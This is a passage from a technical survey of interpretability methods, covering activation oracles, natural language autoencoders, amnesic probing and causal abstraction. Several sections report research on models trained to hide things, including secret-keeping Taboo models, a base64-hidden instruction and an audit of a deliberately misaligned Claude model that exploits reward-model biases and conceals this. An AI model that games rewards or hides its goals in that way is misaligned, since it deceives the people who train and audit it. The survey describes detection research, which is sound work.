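LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the first version and 3% of the time after shuffling. When it read the activations of a target trained on the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the facts the target had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names rather than reading the target's knowledge. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because few of them are common and it had many attempts.

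The zeros in the last row don't necessarily mean that the vectors lacked the answers, since a verbalizer might have difficulty producing a word it had never seen even if the vector contained it. The shuffled version is a fairer test because its answers are ordinary words.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the verbalizer on an invented-word dataset, this time with 200 people and at most ten possible values for each attribute. The target in one experiment had learned the facts too, while the target in the other was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on them.

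| What the target knew | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| The invented facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| None of them | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A faithful verbalizer should have failed in the second experiment, but both methods scored slightly higher than in the first. Guessing explains some of this, since there were at most ten values to choose from. These averages give no evidence that the target's knowledge contributed to the answers. That knowledge was at least partly available in the activations, since a linear probe on the activations of the target that knew the facts averaged 0.25.

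Like a random-model baseline for classifiers, this experiment runs the same verbalizer on a model that lacks the knowledge. It is a more demanding test than using random weights, because the verbalizer can still read an ordinary Llama's activations.

### Activation oracles

Researchers had trained and tested earlier verbalizers only on narrow tasks. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted verbalizers that could answer any question about a model's activations, so they trained them on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions, yes/no questions about a text, and prompts to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received. Each oracle is a fine-tuned copy of its target, which was one of three open models or Claude Haiku 3.5.

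The oracle reads a prompt with one placeholder for each activation. After an early layer, the program changes each placeholder's vector $h$ to

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the target's activation. The fraction keeps the direction of $v$ but gives it length 1, and multiplying by $\lVert h \rVert$ makes it as long as the vector it joins. Activations from any layer therefore arrive at a similar strength.

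The strongest evidence for oracles comes from models trained to keep a secret. Other researchers had fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues gave these models prompts that didn't contain the word and passed the activations to an oracle they had trained only on the original Gemma, so its training couldn't have revealed the secrets either. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. An oracle that always gave the same answer would be right about at most one of the 20 models, or 5%, so this one must have read some of the words from the activations.

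In another test, the secret was an extra instruction written in the prompt in base64, a simple way of encoding text as letters and digits. The oracle recovered it 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is weaker evidence than the Taboo result because anyone who can decode base64 could recover the secret from the prompt, although Karvonen and colleagues write that nobody could recover any of the secrets that way.

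They also repeated the PersonaQA test with shuffled attributes and 100 people. The oracles for the open models named about 14% of the attributes, compared with about 5% for untrained verbalizers. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but oracles with less varied training did about as well on that model. Running an oracle on the original model's activations for the same names would show how much of these scores comes from guessing. The targets answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the targets could say. Because the targets can state these facts, they aren't privileged by Li and colleagues' definition, but they still make a good test because neither the text nor the verbalizer contains them.

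Another design uses subtraction to remove the effect of the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice in one area, such as finance, then gave the original and fine-tuned models the same harmless prompt. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and gave the oracle the difference. Because the prompt was identical, the difference contained only the effect of the fine-tuning. An AI agent using the oracle's descriptions could usually identify the area of the bad advice, about as well as it could with a specialised method that needs tuning for each task.

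Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on seven kinds of yes/no question left out of training, such as questions about the topic of a news article or the language of a text. The oracles did much better than untrained verbalizers. This shows that they can follow new questions, but not that they read anything privileged, because anyone with the text could answer too.

### Same words, different states

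In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracles predicted nearby tokens, so they had a lot of practice at recovering text. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed tests in which that skill wouldn't help. They gave Qwen3-32B 25 problems, each in a complete version and one with a necessary fact missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They took 54 phrases that fit both versions, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's written reasoning. The oracle read the activations on the same phrase in each version and had to judge whether information was missing.

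The oracle gave the same judgement for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. These results suggest that the oracle relied mostly on the words. The activations on such short phrases may also have barely differed, which a linear probe on the same activations could test.

Jakkli and colleagues also asked an oracle about subjects that Qwen3 models censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The oracle's answers correctly indicated that the target was withholding information. But the oracle produced the censored facts even more readily when they gave it no activations. It was a copy of Qwen and had learned the same facts, and its fine-tuning had apparently weakened the censorship. Running a verbalizer without inserting activations is an easy control, and here it showed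 that the oracle didn't need the target's activations to produce the censored facts.

A language-model probe can also miss something the model knows. According to *When activation oracles learn not to read*, an oracle trained on top of a model with a secret word very rarely recovers that word, probably because it inherits the model's tendency not to say it.

Some of Jakkli and colleagues' results favour the oracles. They steered a model by adding a vector for "pirate" to its activations. At low strength the text hardly changed, and a language model that read it did not detect the steering, but the oracle did. In another test they asked the oracle why Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning, at about 2,300 points where the preceding text didn't make it obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were specific and correct. After they removed the cases that a language model could answer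 from the preceding text, about 5% were left.

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) built the control into the training data. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that part. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

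They also argue that some earlier failures came from the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUC was 0.83. Scoring can't fully explain Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy results, though, because they also measured AUC and got 0.60 at best.

The number of activations the oracle receives also affects how well it answers. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation. With the last 50 tokens' activations it scored 2.10, better than Qwen3-8B did when it read the whole text.

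Oracles still fabricate answers. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight samples agree. On Taboo this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four-fifths of the cases. Agreement helps against random errors, but an oracle that answers from its own knowledge can give the same answer every time.

### Descriptions without a question

A question can give away part of its answer. Natural language autoencoders, or NLAs, avoid this by having the verbalizer describe an activation without being asked anything in particular. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together. The first writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the second tries to rebuild $h$ from the description alone. Training minimises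 the average of

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt vector. The descriptions of Claude models' activations let the second model account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The method needs no correct answers about what an activation contains, but it doesn't guarantee true descriptions. A description can include false details as long as they do little harm to the reconstruction. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the true description of an activation scored higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of the same description with one, two or four false claims only 56% to 64% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting the general theme of a description more than its details, especially when the theme recurs over several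 tokens.

An audit of a deliberately misaligned model shows how hard it is to separate the probe's knowledge from that of the model it describes. The audited model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of biases in reward models, then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents equipped with an NLA could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, and the Oxford study sometimes appeared by name in the NLA's descriptions.

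But the researchers had made the NLA from the test model itself, so, as they acknowledge, its weights already contained implicit knowledge of the study. That may not matter to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, because the copy learned it from the same documents. The result is weaker evidence of what the activations represented while the model was, say, adding chocolate to a recipe to please a reward model. Making the NLA from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to show what they represented. It seems feasible, since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, though they haven't studied this carefully.

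A text-only baseline also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, an essay writer's native language and the period of a book. With almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen did better reading an NLA's descriptions of its own activations than reading the text. They take this as evidence that Qwen has knowledge it can't report when asked.

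Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better from the text alone, so the text contained the clues. The NLA may have made Qwen's own conclusions readable, or it may have learned to draw such conclusions itself. Its training began with descriptions that another Claude model had written from the text. Training a copy of Qwen to write the same descriptions from the text, without activations, would help distinguish these explanations.

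Activation-based tools can also lose their advantage over plain text when the model wasn't built to hide something. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such tools, including NLAs, help predict how a change to a prompt will affect a model's behaviour. None of them improved on reading the transcript alone, even after an AI system spent a night optimising how to use them.

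## Does the model use what a probe finds?

Random labels, untrained networks and text-only baselines test where a probe's success comes from, but not whether the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, a researcher has to compare the probe's results with the model's behavior, or change the model's activations and see whether its behavior changes.

### Properties that a task never needed

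Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. They made tense useless by keeping only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, since a property that never varies can't help a network choose between answers. They built similar datasets in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

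The table shows the probes' accuracy on one kind of network, an LSTM that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. The comparison networks were trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would score 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in the training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | Varied | 82.9% | 79.5% | 76.1% |
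| Pre-trained | Constant | 82.8% | 78.8% | 75.5% |
| Random | Varied | 63.8% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| Random | Constant | 63.1% | 69.1% | 63.8% |

Making a property useless for the task had almost no effect on how well a probe could read it. Much of the information came from the pre-trained word vectors, but some remained when the vectors started out random. The probes can't have memorised the tense of each verb, because the verbs in the test sentences didn't occur in the probes' training sentences.

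The control was imperfect because the rules that Ravichander and colleagues used to sort sentences by tense agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably got in. A second experiment with artificial strings avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at random into half of the strings. The c was noise, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states did the task equally well but kept less information about the c.

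A probe would have scored about the same whether or not the model needed tense, so these results don't show that an ordinary inference model ignores tense.

### Removing a property

If a model uses a property, removing the property from its activations should make the model worse at its job. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method. They train a linear probe for the property and delete the direction it relies on. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the new vector is

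$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

The old probe no longer works, but a new one may find another direction that predicts the label. So they train a new probe, delete its directions too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they pass the altered vectors to the rest of the model and measure its performance.

They applied the method to the vectors that BERT uses for its final prediction of each word. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and before any removal it was right 94% of the time. As a control, they also deleted the same number of random directions.

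| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

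Elazar and colleagues found that probes could read the starts and ends of phrases with over 80% accuracy, but deleting this information didn't make the model worse at predicting words. Deleting the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered the model's word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, although the probe read them only a little more accurately. Across the six properties tested, a probe's accuracy didn't correlate with how much deleting the property hurt the model's predictions. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundaries show that a property can be easy to read at a point where the model doesn't use it.

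BERT may have used phrase boundaries in its middle layers. When the researchers hid each word from BERT and deleted information at intermediate layers, removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle of the network.

The errors on hidden words also show that BERT uses part-of-speech information to tell which positions call for a grammatical word. When this information was removed, BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In the sentences that the researchers inspected, BERT predicted "rotate" in place of "and", and "say" in place of "of".

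### Collateral damage

In the first row of the table, removing 738 directions from BERT's 768-number vectors leaves little information of any kind. Deleting random directions instead lowered accuracy to 12.3%, so only about five of the 87 lost points are specific to dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model as extra numbers and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% for dependency labels, so the deletions must have removed other information too.

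*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the experiment with two ways of removing a property that change the vectors less. For each label, mean projection deletes the direction from the average vector of all other words to the average vector of the words with that label. LEACE also makes a single small change, and is proven to remove everything a linear probe could use. The table shows word prediction after each kind of removal, with the result of removing equally many random directions in brackets.

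| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech (45 tags) | Part of speech (12 tags) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, random deletions did more harm than targeted ones for two of the three properties, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses those two. With the gentler methods, targeted deletions always did more harm than random ones. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the first results suggested. Removing dependency labels lowered BERT's score by 87 points in the original experiment, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE.

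Even when fewer directions are deleted, a direction that predicts one property may also carry another. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even in ideal conditions, where the property has its own features, separate from those the model needs for its task, and these features predict the property perfectly. If the task features also separate the examples nearest the probe's boundary, training the probe will still give the task features some weight, because that moves those examples further from the boundary.

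A made-up example shows the consequence. Suppose a vector has two numbers, the first for a person's profession and the second for gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first number alone. A gender probe should use only the second, but it learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). For a person with the vector (1, 2), removing this direction gives

$$(1, 2) - 2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (-0.32, 0.24)$$

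The first number is now negative, so the classifier gets the profession wrong. A researcher would conclude that the classifier had been using gender, when it had used only profession.

The gentler methods share this weakness. If profession and gender are correlated in the data, the average vectors for men and women also differ in the first number, so mean projection alters it too. Random directions are a poor control for this because they rarely carry information the model uses. In BERT, a direction that separates determiners from nouns probably also helps identify the word "the", and deleting that direction could hurt word prediction for that reason alone.

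### Editing a chessboard

A researcher can also change a property's value instead of deleting the property, and check whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Board games suit this test because their rules determine what should happen.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 only on lists of chess moves. In games outside its training data, its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. Linear probes could read from its activations which piece, if any, stood on each square, scoring above 0.94 at the best layers.

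The moves determine the board, so a strong enough probe could work out the position for itself, and Davis and Sukthankar report no untrained network for comparison. But they did test whether the model uses the probe's directions. Each probe has one direction $u$ for each kind of piece on each square, and subtracting it should erase that piece:

$$x' = x - \eta\, \frac{u}{\lVert u \rVert}\, \lVert \mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) \rVert$$

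Here $x$ is the activation vector, $\eta$ is the strength of the edit, and the last factor scales the edit to the size of the normalised activations. In one game, the model gave a probability of 0.76 to moving White's pawn on e4. After the researchers erased that pawn, the model gave 0.39 to moving a different pawn and 0.30 to moving a knight.

They repeated this over the first 25 moves of 500 games, each time erasing the piece that the model was about to move. With a well-chosen strength, 92% of the edits succeeded, meaning the model assigned its probability to moves that were legal on the edited board. The right strength was about 0.3 for most of the game and higher for the first move or two. Stronger edits made the output worse, perhaps because they overwrote other information about the position.

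This is much better evidence of use than the probe's accuracy. But it may not show that the model uses a whole board. Most moves by the other pieces stay legal when one piece disappears, so an edit that only made moves from e4 less likely would also score well. A stricter test would count moves that become legal only because of the edit, such as a rook's move through the vacated square. Othello provides a harder test, since changing the colour of one disc makes some moves legal and others illegal. Nanda and colleagues changed the Othello model's moves by editing its activations along the directions of their "mine" and "theirs" probes.

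### Syntax probes and grammatical judgements

Results for natural language are less encouraging. If syntax probes measure something that models rely on, models with better probe scores should make better grammatical judgements. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this prediction on 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Their main probe learns a matrix $B$ such that, for any two words in a sentence,

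$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx d_{ij}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the number of links between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. Joining the words that the probe places closest together gives a predicted tree, and the score is the share of true links that it contains. The researchers compared these scores with results on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

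The probe's score explained about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models, which is not statistically significant. A second syntax probe did no better, and a third had no relation to accuracy. The main probe's score correlated significantly with accuracy in only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Even that correlation may be a coincidence, because a control probe that had learned only how similar words are in meaning also correlated strongly with one of the BLiMP tests, on irregular word forms.

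Agarwal and colleagues then looked at single links in some of the hardest tests. For example, a model would seem to need the link between a verb and its subject to choose between "bark" and "barks". The probe's search for the link and the model's choice of word both succeeded or both failed only 40% to 60% of the time, while two unrelated coin flips would match 50% of the time.

The comparison between models is weaker evidence than the comparison of single links, because most of the 32 models scored between roughly 78% and 86% on BLiMP, and it is hard to find a correlation among models that differ so little. Neither result proves that models don't use syntax. They may use a grammatical structure other than the trees that the probes learned to predict, or combine those trees with other cues. But a syntax probe's score seems to be a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar directly.

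### Counting letters

The syntax study found that probes and models disagreed, but it tested them on different questions. Datta and colleagues tested both on the same question. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", where the correct answer was equally often 1, 2 or 3. The models were right little more than a third of the time, which is close to chance. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama chose among the three numbers almost at random.

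Linear probes could nevertheless recover the correct count from the activations. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were over 90% accurate in early layers on single tokens and over 80% at the end of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80%. Some information was lost by that point, but far more remained than the model's answers suggest. Probes could also recover the count when the model's answer was wrong.

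Datta and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to earlier layers, to track how much more probable the model's answer was than the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, this gap grew by about 9 percentage points in the last layer's attention and 8 in its feed-forward network. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the change, about 7.5 points, came from the last feed-forward network. Datta and colleagues conclude that a few late components suppress the correct answer. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions trained to follow instructions had the same pattern.

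The word "suppress" may be too strong. They calculated the gap only for prompts that the model got wrong, so it had to be positive by the final layer. If the middle layers favour no number over another, the gap must grow in the later layers, even if nothing acts against the correct answer. The gap also grows when a wrong answer becomes more likely at the expense of unrelated words.

Activation patching gives some independent support. The researchers saved activations from one prompt, inserted them into a run on a prompt with a different word or letter, and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. Patching one attention head in Qwen's last layer moved the output 10% to 15% away from that answer. No single head clearly carried the count from the word to the end of the prompt. A more direct test would be to switch off the supposed suppressors and see whether the model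 starts to count correctly.

Datta and colleagues also write that the models compute the correct answer internally. The probes support only the weaker claim that a linear classifier trained on thousands of labelled words can recover the count. The later layers may never have learned to extract it.

### Interventions have a strength problem too

Changing the activations can have the same main difficulty as probing, even though the model itself has to respond to the change. Researchers often train the intervention, and a trained intervention can learn the task just as a probe can.

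The problem is clearest in causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose the input has four parts, and the network must say whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do:

$$y = \big[(x_1 = x_2) = (x_3 = x_4)\big]$$

One possible algorithm first computes whether $x_1 = x_2$ and stores the result. To test whether the network does this, a researcher runs it on one input where both pairs match, so the answer is yes, and on another where the first pair differs. She then takes the part of the second run's activations that supposedly stores the result for the first pair and copies it into the first run. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to no.

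The stored result is probably not in a few separate neurons, so the researcher trains an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that rearranges the activations to put the result in known positions. The full intervention is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_1), \phi(h_2))\big)$$

where "swap" copies the chosen positions from the second vector into the first. Training adjusts $\phi$ until the network's answers after a swap agree with the algorithm's. The score is the share of new swaps on which they agree.

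Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect map exists between practically any network and any algorithm for the same task. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
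4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own vector, an unlimited map can use that vector to look up the input, like the serial number in Hewitt's third box. The map can then compute what the algorithm would output after the swap and return a vector that makes the network produce the same output. The fifth assumption covers the case without a swap, where $\phi$ and its inverse cancel out and the network gives its original output.

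Nikolaou and colleagues' proof suggests that the second assumption is realistic for language models. The third can fail in theory, though Sutter and colleagues say it seems to hold in practice.

A theorem about all possible maps doesn't show that training will find a bad one, so the researchers tested whether it would. On the matching task, a small network with random weights agreed with the algorithm on more than 80% of swaps when the map was complex enough, compared with about 50% for guessing. In the trained network, the stored results seemed harder to find in the third layer when the maps were linear, but all three layers scored nearly perfectly with nonlinear maps. The apparent location of the results therefore depended on the map.

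They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores whether the names come in the order ABBA, as here, or ABAB, and picks the name. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, so the maps must have supplied the solution. This result goes beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

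### Restricting the map and testing it on new names

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model Sutter and colleagues tried, with 410 million parameters, a linear map's score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly perfectly from the start. The linear result looks more like a measurement of the model, but Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify that intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves. They would also miss anything the model stores nonlinearly, so the dispute over simple and powerful probes applies here too.

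Another remedy is to require the map to work on inputs unlike those used to train it. The theorem does not establish whether a map learned from limited data will generalise. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map did badly, which suggests that it had learned about particular names rather than their order. This test would be most informative if researchers ran it on both a trained and an untrained network. If the map handled new names only on the trained network, that would be good evidence that the model contributes something. Control tasks can also help, and Sutter and colleagues note that Arora and colleagues adapted them to interventions in 2024.

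A researcher can also build an intervention without training it on its results. Davis and Sukthankar took their directions from probes trained to identify the pieces on a chessboard, and used the model's moves after an edit only to choose the edit's strength. The few numbers that set the strength can't encode the rules of chess, so when the model switched to legal moves, its knowledge of which moves were legal must have come from its own weights.
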